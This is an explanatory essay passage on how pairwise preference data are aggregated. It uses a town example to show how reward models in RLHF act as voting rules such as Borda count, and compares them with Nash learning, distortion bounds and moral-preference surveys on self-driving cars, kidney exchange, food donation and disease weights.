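
Applying the idea to the hundred transitive residents shows how the two measures conflict.

| Value systems | Best choice of rankings | Answers that match |
|---|---|---|
| One | Equality, liberty, security | 58% |
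| Two | The above, and security, equality, liberty | 82% |
| Three | The above, and liberty, security, equality | 95% |
| Six | All possible rankings | 100% |

Any two of the three value systems disagree about two thirds of the pairs, but when there are six systems, the most similar ones disagree about only a third, so the extra groups add little. Three seems a sensible number for this town, but there is no general rule for how many answers a description may get wrong.

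*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of groups depend on how far people are willing to compromise. Each person starts with their own value system and a limit on how different another person's can be. A program connects people who are within each other's limits. It then moves each person's value system towards those of their connections, while also pulling it back towards the original. If two connected people's value systems drift too far apart, the connection breaks. People who remain connected end up with a shared value system.

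They applied this to 876 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, one large and many with a single person. Loosening the limits reduced this to eight groups, then three, then one. With eight groups, the policy of making the municipality a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country ranked first for one group and last for another, a disagreement that a single average would have hidden.

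Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people were generally closer to their group's value system than to the single result from ℓp regression. Any method that allows more groups should fit better, since giving each person their own group would make the fit perfect. A more serious weakness is that nobody asked the participants how far they would compromise. The researchers set the same limits for everyone, based on how much people's views differed, so people in the same group have similar views but might not accept the group's agreement.

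Separate agreements are useful when different people can have different policies. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could vary its energy policy by area if people with similar views live near each other. But the municipality has only one budget, so if the groups disagree about it, the council still has to choose between them or combine their views. If there were three groups of 35, 30 and 20 residents whose rankings formed a cycle, the majority preferences would also form a cycle, which is Condorcet's paradox.

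## What ordering does a trained preference model give?

Developers of AI chatbots also combine many people's judgements, although they rarely describe it as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read a prompt and two possible responses, then choose the better one. The developers pool these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores every response. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) ask which voting rule this procedure amounts to.

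Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, as in the three-value example. When they train the chatbot, they add a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal result of this training, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to name equality, liberty or security as the most important value, and its developers then train it on the town's answers. The fitted scores were 0.20 for equality, −0.07 for security and −0.13 for liberty. If β is 1, the trained chatbot names equality 40% of the time, security 31% and liberty 29%. If β is 10, the figures are 91%, 6% and 3%. Strong training can therefore turn small differences in score into large differences in behaviour.

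### Borda count by default

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effects of what they call hidden context, which is anything that influences people's answers but is missing from the data. Examples are who gave the answer, their mood, and how they interpreted the instructions. Pooled data nearly always have some hidden context, because the reward model gives a response the same score whoever reads it.

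A trained preference model's fitted scores provably rank responses by Borda count if the data are unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the model can give each response any score. This holds even if the answers come from people with completely different values and the Bradley–Terry model is false.

This is why the town's scores put security above liberty, with 95 wins to 90, although 60% of residents prefer liberty to security. A developer who saw only the scores would not know that most residents disagree with this part of the order.

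Some developers replace the answers for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores then follow Copeland's rule, under which the town's three values tie.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Of the hundred transitive residents described earlier, 35 rank equality first, liberty second and security third. If six of them falsely put liberty above equality, liberty's total rises to 96, equality's falls to 109, and security's stays at 95. Liberty then places ahead of security, and the final order matches the six residents' true ranking.

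### Which pairs people see

As with security and equality earlier, the order of liberty and security depends on how often people compare the two. The table shows the fitted scores when the other two pairs have a hundred answers each and the percentages stay the same.

| Answers on liberty and security | Equality | Liberty | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| 125 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
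| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.27 |

With more than 125 answers, liberty moves ahead of security. A developer could easily collect 25% more answers for one pair than for another without noticing.

Halpern and colleagues give a version of the Borda result that explains the change. If the two items in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool, the scores rank items by their chance of beating a random item from that pool (counting a comparison of an item with itself as a tie). The last row of the table corresponds to a pool in which liberty and security each appear ten times as often as equality. Liberty beats a random item from this pool 54% of the time and security does so 45% of the time, mainly because the two are now compared with each other so often.

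For a chatbot, the pool usually consists of responses written by a language model, and many of them may say the same thing in different words. Suppose the researcher adds "order" to the town's list, and residents treat it exactly as they treat security. Liberty beats order by 60 to 40, just as it beats security, so its total rises to 150 wins. Security and order split evenly with each other, which brings each to 145. Adding a near-synonym has moved liberty ahead of security, although no resident has changed their mind.

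Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, correct for this by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. Counting security and order half as much each restores the original scores. The developer still has to decide when two responses are similar enough to share their weight, and that can also be a question about values, since some people would say that security and order are quite different.

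### Average benefit or compromise?

An alternative to Borda count is to choose whatever benefits people most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an imagined chatbot that advises students on university admissions to show how the two methods can conflict. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 20, showing it gives an average gain of 3.2 units. But 80% of the answers are against showing it, so the reward model scores showing it lower than leaving it out.

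The two standards sometimes agree. If the hidden context affects every response in the same way, like random noise with the same spread, the fitted scores rank responses by average benefit. But the standards can disagree even when the majority prefers the more beneficial response in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons like these, however many answers it uses.

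A response's Borda score is its average percentile in people's rankings. Someone who would be ruined by the bottom response and someone who would find it slightly dull both put it at the same percentile, so extreme benefits and harms count for less than they would in an average of the benefits and harms themselves. This can be a protection, since a rule that follows the strongest feelings could let a few fanatics control the result.

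Defenders of Borda count usually say that it finds compromises. Halpern and colleagues say it rewards responses that many people find acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. This seems a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. Critics reply that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

The defence doesn't always fit what the rule does. Among the hundred transitive residents, 40 rank security last and only 35 rank liberty last, so liberty is less divisive. Security still scores higher, because 35 people rank it first and only 25 rank liberty first. Which response looks like the compromise also depends on the other responses in the pool, so near-synonyms can change it.

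### When scores depend on features

In the town, each value could have any score. A reward model can't store a separate score for every possible response, so it calculates scores from features of the text. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features, with the same weights for every response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested such linear scores against two requirements:

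- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a ranking, the scores give the same ranking.

When every response can have its own score, Borda count guarantees the first requirement but not the second. Ge and colleagues proved that linear scores fitted by a broad class of methods, including Bradley–Terry, can violate both.

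In this example, adapted from their proof, three residents compare four budgets. Two want as much as possible spent on schools and police combined. The third wants as little as possible spent on schools and doesn't care how much is spent on police.

| Budget | Change for schools | Change for police | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | 0.87 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.002 | +0.003 | −0.0002 |

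All three residents prefer D to C, two because total spending rises and one because spending on schools falls. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives schools a weight of about 0.35 and police about 0.18, which puts D just below C.

The model would put D and C in the right order only if its weight on police were more than two thirds of its weight on schools. That would worsen its predictions for the other five pairs, on which the residents disagree. Those pairs dominate the fit because their budgets differ by hundreds of times as much as those of D and C. The example also breaks the second requirement, since a majority prefers D to C and the majorities form a ranking.

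The mistake here is tiny, and a proof that such cases exist doesn't show that they are common. Unanimity is also rare among thousands of respondents. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) argue in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the mistake matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model could then prefer a response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

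They also show that more flexible scores don't solve the problem. Unanimity can still fail when the scores are polynomials of any fixed degree, or come from a simple neural network of any fixed width greater than one. The proof uses a larger counterexample for a more flexible model, with 8 items for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, linear scores respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every mixture of features evenly and the two items in each pair always differ by the same amount. Large differences would then no longer outweigh small ones like the one between C and D. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with such data. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighting that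 restores both requirements, but Hollender and Kraiczy claim this only for unanimity.

Ge and colleagues found a rule for linear scores, based on Copeland's, that meets both requirements. It combines majorities directly, so developers can't adopt it just by changing the data for their usual fitting method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what a reward model has to give up to meet the two requirements.

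Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into the information its features lose and the cycles its scores can't represent. The choice of features affects both. Suppose the features can't distinguish liberty from security. The model can then learn only that equality beats this merged item 57.5% of the time, which two scores can fit perfectly. If a feature separates liberty from security, the model can represent more of what people said, but the answers now contain a cycle that no scores can fit.

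In the experiments with simulated and real preferences, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A model can give extra features no weight, so with enough data and a perfect fit they shouldn't increase its total error. The higher error with more features probably reflects limited data or imperfect training, which weakens the case for using few features.

### Training without scores

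*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that any method based on scores assumes transitive preferences. Munos and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed to do without scores. Their method starts with a model that takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. It then looks for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each response, that no rival policy beats on average:

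choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two chatbots compete to give the preferred response. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drifting, it is a maximal lottery. For the town, the probabilities are again 2/7 for equality, 1/7 for liberty and 4/7 for security. A chatbot that always named equality, which has the highest Bradley–Terry score, would lose 55% of its contests against one that always named security.

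The lottery has other advantages over scores. Its result doesn't depend on how often people compared each pair, as long as there are enough answers to estimate every percentage. Adding an exact duplicate of a value also doesn't change the other values' probabilities. If the town adds "order" and residents treat it just like security, the two share security's 4/7.

But small changes in opinion can have large effects. If 51% of residents preferred order to security, order would get the whole 4/7 and security nothing. If six of the 55 residents who put security above equality changed their minds, equality would beat both other values, and its probability would jump from 2/7 to 1. In the Borda count, the same six people would move only six points from security to equality.

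Two people who ask the chatbot the same question may also get different answers by chance. This is harder to accept when they want advice on a moral problem than when they want a poem recommended.

Finding the equilibrium is also difficult. A computer can solve for it directly when the list of responses is short, but a chatbot has unlimited possible responses. Developers therefore approximate it by self-play, in which the chatbot's responses compete against others from itself or an earlier version. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges, but finds that it may be unstable and proposes a steadier version. In practice, developers also keep a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

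### How much average benefit is lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare training methods by how far they can fall short of the highest possible average benefit. They assume that each response gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that people choose between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. If one response is better for someone by d, that person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)), so a larger η means that people more reliably choose the response that is better for them.

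A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the method's choice, in the worst case that fits the answers. A distortion of 5 means some other choice could have given five times the average benefit.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose η is 10, and 9% of people get a benefit of 1 from response X and nothing from Y. The other 91% get 0.02 from Y and nothing from X. The first group nearly always chooses X. The second group has only a weak preference for Y, so it still chooses X 45% of the time. X gets 49.96% of the answers and narrowly loses, even though its average benefit is 0.09 and Y's is 0.018.

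Any method that follows the majority here gets about a fifth of the possible benefit. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison and η is large, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2 in some case. Nash learning achieves this limit, so no method that uses the same information has a better guarantee.

Reward models do worse than Nash learning. According to Halpern and colleagues, a method that picks the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most some multiple of η². When there is a limit on how far the chatbot can drift, the gap between reward models and Nash learning becomes exponential. If the pairs aren't drawn independently at random, the reward model's distortion has no upper limit, so the choice of pairs can affect more than the order of two close values.

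These guarantees describe the worst case, so a method with a poor guarantee may still do well on ordinary questions. Distortion also assumes that we can put everyone's benefits on a common scale, and Arrow thought such comparisons between people were meaningless. Someone who agrees with Arrow can still prefer Nash learning because it respects majorities, but not because of its distortion.

### Groups that single answers can't reveal

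Responses can also be ranked by standards other than average benefit. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a more egalitarian standard would choose the first. One such standard, Nash welfare, multiplies people's benefits together. For two people, one from each half, the first response scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second scores 3 × 1 = 3.

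Halpern and colleagues report two studies in which a single comparison from each person could not show which response a more egalitarian standard would favour, even in simple models where people judge responses by weighted features. In such cases, the answers would split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent between the two responses, and adding respondents wouldn't distinguish the two situations.

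Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect such disagreements from pooled answers by giving each response a range of scores. One version of their model is Thurstone's equation with a separate spread for each item. In 2023 they tested the idea on data in which some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, with no labels showing which criterion each person had used. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful response a higher score for 25% of prompts that tried to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range, this fell to 13% with the best version of their model, which was only slightly worse at recognising helpful responses. The language models they used are now old. A wide range also shows only that people may disagree about a response, not who disagrees or how many groups there are.

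Asking each person a second question can show which preferences occur together. Suppose half of a town chooses higher taxes over lower taxes, and half chooses more police over fewer. We can't tell whether the two halves are the same people unless each resident answers both questions, which lets us count how many hold each combination of views. The two studies found that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what share of the population holds each set of weights. A developer could then choose a chatbot's behaviour by average benefit, Nash welfare or some other standard. Many annotators already judge more than one pair, so developers may only need to record which answers came from the same person.

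## What happened when moral questions were put this way?

Researchers have used people's comparisons to set priorities for car crashes, kidney transplants, food donations, illnesses and research projects. Most of this work dates from before 2023, and researchers have since mainly asked whether it was right to use the answers this way.

### Cars

On the Moral Machine website, visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, although the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

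Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these comparisons, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that chooses between crashes:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes, which differ in features such as the number, age and gender of the victims.
2. A statistical model estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature.
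3. The system averages these weights into a single model of society.
4. When a car faces a new dilemma, the model predicts how people would rank the options, and a voting rule picks one.

The fourth step applies only if the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters when society's rankings follow Thurstone's model with equal fluctuations. The option with the highest score then wins, or at least ties, under the Borda count, Copeland's rule and most other common rules.

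The rules agree because the third step has already removed the conflicts between them. When we fitted Thurstone's model to the town's preferences, it predicted that 57% of residents prefer equality to security. Any of these rules would choose equality, although 55% of residents actually prefer security.

The data are also limited because the visitors were volunteers and made about 14 comparisons each on average, fewer than the few dozen the researchers' outline suggests. The researchers tested the system on simulated voters and on the Moral Machine data. These tests can show how well the system reproduces people's answers, but not whether a car should follow them.

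*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that, according to Awad, the website was meant only to describe people's preferences, and asks how we could know that the system's choices are in fact moral. Others continued to look for suitable voting rules, and *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists kidney exchange and advice to judges among the possible uses. Regulators could also reject the whole approach. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving concluded that cars must not choose between victims by personal features such as age or gender.

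### Kidneys

Some patients have a willing kidney donor who isn't compatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and several sets may tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's judgements to break these ties.

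They first asked 100 people online which features of patients a kidney policy should and shouldn't consider. The features people most often said it should consider were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of eight invented patients, and a Bradley–Terry model was used to estimate from their answers how strongly each patient was preferred.

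| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Comparisons won | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | No | 94% | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Yes | 77% | 0.24 |
| 30 | 5 a day | No | 63% | 0.10 |
| 70 | 1 a month | No | 56% | 0.07 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Yes | 44% | 0.04 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Yes | 36% | 0.02 |
| 70 | 5 a day | No | 24% | 0.01 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Yes | 6% | 0.003 |

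The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total strength. It therefore never gives up a transplant to favour a higher-ranked patient.

Noothigattu and colleagues object to using the strengths as measures of benefit. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the model gives the young patient nine times the strength, but saving her need not be nine times as valuable. This could affect who gets a kidney. Suppose one set of swaps would save the first and last patients in the table, and another would save two patients like the second. The first set has the higher total strength, 1.003 compared with 0.47. If the weights instead fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, the second set would have the higher total, 1.998 compared with 1.993.

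Freedman and colleagues tried those equal steps in a simulated exchange and found that the order of the patients mattered, but the equal steps made very little difference. About 62% of patients found a match over five simulated years with or without priorities, but with priorities the top group did so nearly twice as often as the bottom group. Nearly all the change fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

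Freedman and colleagues advise against using these weights in a real exchange, because their sample was not representative and they think patients, donors and surgeons should have a say. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) followed up this work by focusing on differences between people. The later kidney studies already described found that people often change their answers to hard cases and often prefer to flip a coin.

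### Food donations

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues involved the people affected much more closely in their WeBuildAI project, published in 2019. They worked with a non-profit organisation whose volunteers deliver surplus food. Someone has to decide which charity receives each donation. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff compared possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last delivery.

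Each participant's answers produced a model of her views. She could also write her own scoring rules and then choose whether the model or the rules represented her better. For every new donation, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings.

Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues reported that taking part made participants see the process as fairer. The system also distributed food better by the project's own measures. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that people trust AI tools more when they understand how and why the tools use particular data. It also warns that people may tire of being consulted if their input changes nothing.

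These participants were a small group who knew the service well. Their reaction is good evidence that such a process can be accepted within an organisation, but much weaker evidence that it would be accepted for a national policy on kidneys.

### Illnesses

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. It gives every condition a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death) so that it can add years of illness to years lost through early death. Panels of health professionals supplied the early weights. For the 2010 edition, Joshua Salomon and colleagues surveyed about 30,000 people in five countries and online.

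Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. A model similar to Thurstone's then put 220 health states on a scale. These comparisons can't show where 0 and 1 lie on that scale, so some respondents also compared health programmes, such as one that prevents deaths and one that prevents an illness.

Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. The new weights noticeably changed the estimates. For instance, the weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2.

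Part of the agreement may come from the wording of the question. "Who is healthier?" is closer to a factual question than "Whose condition should we prevent first?" Someone can think a blind person is healthier than a person in constant pain and still consider preventing blindness a high priority. A health ministry that uses the weights to set its budget is treating answers to the first question as answers to the second.

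### Research projects

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Nuño Sempere, one of its researchers, had six colleagues compare 15 pieces of writing by saying how many times as valuable one was as another. The pieces ranged from a comment on setting up a charity to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Moss (2022) reanalysed the answers with a regression on the logarithms of the ratios.

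Agreement among the six researchers was 0.70 on an index where 1 is perfect, which impressed Moss. Between pairs of researchers, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.91. However, the items differed so much in value that some agreement was almost guaranteed. One researcher's answers imply that Shannon's paper was worth about half a billion times as much as the comment. People who agree that the paper was worth vastly more may still disagree about two similar grant applications, which is the kind of choice a funder usually faces.

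The individual answers were also imprecise. For five of the six researchers, answers were typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For the sixth, the factor was about 9, but it fell to 2.4 when Moss removed four outlying answers. Even after Moss combined the results from all six, the 95% interval for the value of Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times that of the reference item.

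Moss advises people not to try to be consistent, because they would then infer later answers from earlier ones and the errors would no longer be independent. He also sees no statistical reason to prevent cycles. This is good advice for estimating values a person already holds, but if she is still working out what she values, noticing a contradiction may help her.

### Agreement, acceptance and use

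| Project | Agreement between people | Acceptance by participants | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Broad on numbers of lives, weaker on age | Not tested | A proposal for cars |
| Kidney weights | Strong on the best and worst patients, weaker between | Not tested | Simulation only |
| WeBuildAI | Participants balanced fairness and efficiency differently | Good | Designed for a working service |
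| Disability weights | High across surveys | Not tested | Used in global health estimates |
| Research projects | 0.70 overall | Not tested | None reported |

WeBuildAI, the project in which people knew they disagreed, has the best evidence of acceptance. Participants could check their own models and understood that other people's models would vote too. High agreement doesn't guarantee acceptance, because people can agree on a ranking and still object to how it is used.

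A ranking can also hide disagreement when a computer applies it. The strengths estimated for the kidney patients imply that about 60% of people would choose the 30-year-old heavy drinker over the 70-year-old who rarely drinks and has no cancer, but when everything else is equal, the algorithm chooses the younger patient every time. A lottery with 60–40 odds would better reflect the split in opinion, though many people would dislike leaving the decision to chance.

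### Should the ranking guide action?

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer. Most people in many societies once accepted slavery, so a majority can be badly wrong about a moral question. A majority's preference is therefore not enough, by itself, to justify making a car or a hospital follow it.

One possible reason, as in the argument for Kemeny's rule, is that a majority's view is evidence of what is right. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views may cancel out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". But combining views also strengthens mistakes that people share. If 101 people judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

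We can't check how often people are right about morality, but the argument is more convincing when people from different backgrounds agree, and still agree after hearing objections. None of the large surveys tested the effect of objections. In the kidney survey, the average respondent took seven minutes to read the instructions and answer 28 questions, or at most 15 seconds per question.

Another possible reason is democratic legitimacy. On this view, a fair procedure can give a decision authority even if the decision is mistaken, as when an elected government passes a bad law. Somebody has to set the priorities, and Freedman and colleagues say that real kidney exchanges often use weights that a committee chose in an ad hoc and opaque way. A survey at least lets the public see where the weights came from.

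This is a good argument for consulting people, but a survey has few of the features that make a democratic decision legitimate. Voters usually know they are taking part in a decision, hear arguments from both sides, and can later remove the people responsible. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no such opportunities. WeBuildAI came closer, because the people affected helped design the system.

Legitimacy also depends on how a procedure treats minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, raise this problem for systems that average people's weights. Suppose 70% of a town judges budgets only by equality and 30% only by liberty. The averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so when the groups disagree about two budgets, the minority wins only if the budgets' difference in liberty is more than 7/3 times their difference in equality. If all sizes of difference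 up to some maximum are equally likely, the minority wins about 21% of disputes. That is less than its share of the population, but it would win none if each dispute were decided by majority vote.

### Prejudice and the choice of features

Some preferences shouldn't count at all, however many people hold them. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare people of higher social status, but few people would defend a car that swerved towards a homeless person to save an executive. Keswani and colleagues describe moral preferences as judgements that are meant to be impartial, but people's answers don't always meet that standard.

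The usual response is to exclude unacceptable features in advance. Freedman and colleagues did this by asking people which features a policy should consider, and most did not find race acceptable. But this check is also a survey, so it can't remove a prejudice that most people share. If the researchers exclude features on their own judgement, the ranking is no longer the only source of authority, because they are also relying on a moral standard that didn't come from the public. Relying on such a standard may well be right, since laws against discrimination also limit what majorities can do.

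Excluding a feature doesn't always exclude prejudice, because a respondent who dislikes a group can favour other features that its members are less likely to have.

The designer influences the result even when nobody is prejudiced. Freedman and colleagues mentioned age as an example when they asked people for features, and 80 answers then included it. They kept only the three most popular features, so they left out whether a patient had dependents, which 18 answers had said should count and five had said shouldn't.

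The levels chosen for each feature also affect the results. Drinking seemed to count for more than other health problems in the survey, which compared five drinks a day with one a month, and a cancer in remission with no cancer. The order might well have been reversed if the survey had used two drinks a week and an active cancer. Letting participants help choose the features, as in WeBuildAI, reduces the designer's influence, but someone must still turn "drinks too much" into a number.

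### Principles about the whole rule

Flanigan and Si identify a problem that would remain even if the respondents were unprejudiced and the features were right. Most surveys ask about one case at a time, while some values concern how a rule treats people across many cases. Flanigan and Si discuss three of them:

- egalitarianism, which requires that nobody does too badly in the long run;
- proportionality, which requires that each group gets its proper share;
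- equal treatment, which requires that the rule treats similar people alike.

Suppose Anna has to award two equal grants, and the candidates for both are her brother and a stranger. She gives 90% of the weight to egalitarianism and 10% to helping her family. A researcher asks her who should get the first grant, without saying who will get the second. Egalitarianism favours whichever candidate won't get the second grant. If Anna treats both possibilities alike, egalitarianism favours neither candidate overall, so her concern for her family decides. She picks her brother for the first grant and, for the same reason, for the second.

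A system that learns from these answers will infer that she cares only about her family and will give her brother both grants. By her own weights, that outcome scores 0.10 out of 1, while one grant each would score 0.95. Asking more questions of the same kind can't correct the mistake, because someone who cared only about family would give the same answers. Flanigan and Si prove that this holds for any principle whose implications cancel out exactly in each individual case.

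When the implications don't quite cancel out, the answers can be misleading in another way. Suppose a council has two parks to build and wants the north of the town to get 55% of them and the south 45%. We can measure how far a plan is from this target by adding the squares of the two gaps:

| Plan | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| One park each | 0.005 |
| Both in the north | 0.405 |
| Both in the south | 0.605 |

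If the second park goes in the south, putting the first in the north improves the plan by 0.6. If the second goes in the north, putting the first in the south improves it by 0.4. A person who averages over the two possibilities will choose the north for both parks. The system then learns to build both parks in the north, although her principle strongly favours putting one in each area.

These results depend on how people answer when a question leaves out the other cases. Flanigan and Si assume that people give equal weight to everything the rule might do in those cases. A real respondent might instead remember that she gave the first grant to her brother, and give the second to the stranger. Her answers would then look inconsistent to a researcher who expected one fixed ranking of the candidates. Flanigan and Si suggest that some answers look inconsistent because people hold principles that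 make one choice depend on others. Their argument is mathematical, and they don't measure how often this happens.

In the kidney simulation, the top group found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom group. Respondents compared two patients at a time, and nobody asked them whether the difference between the groups should be that large. Someone could favour the younger patient in every comparison and still think it is too large.

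Flanigan and Si propose first asking people to state their principles in words, then using comparisons to estimate how much each principle matters. This is so far only a proposal, and researchers would have to make further choices to turn a sentence about fairness into a formula. Researchers could also keep the pairwise format but compare whole rules. For example, they could show respondents simulated results of the exchange with and without priorities and ask which they prefer. Such questions take longer to understand than a choice between two patients, so each person could answer fewer of them.
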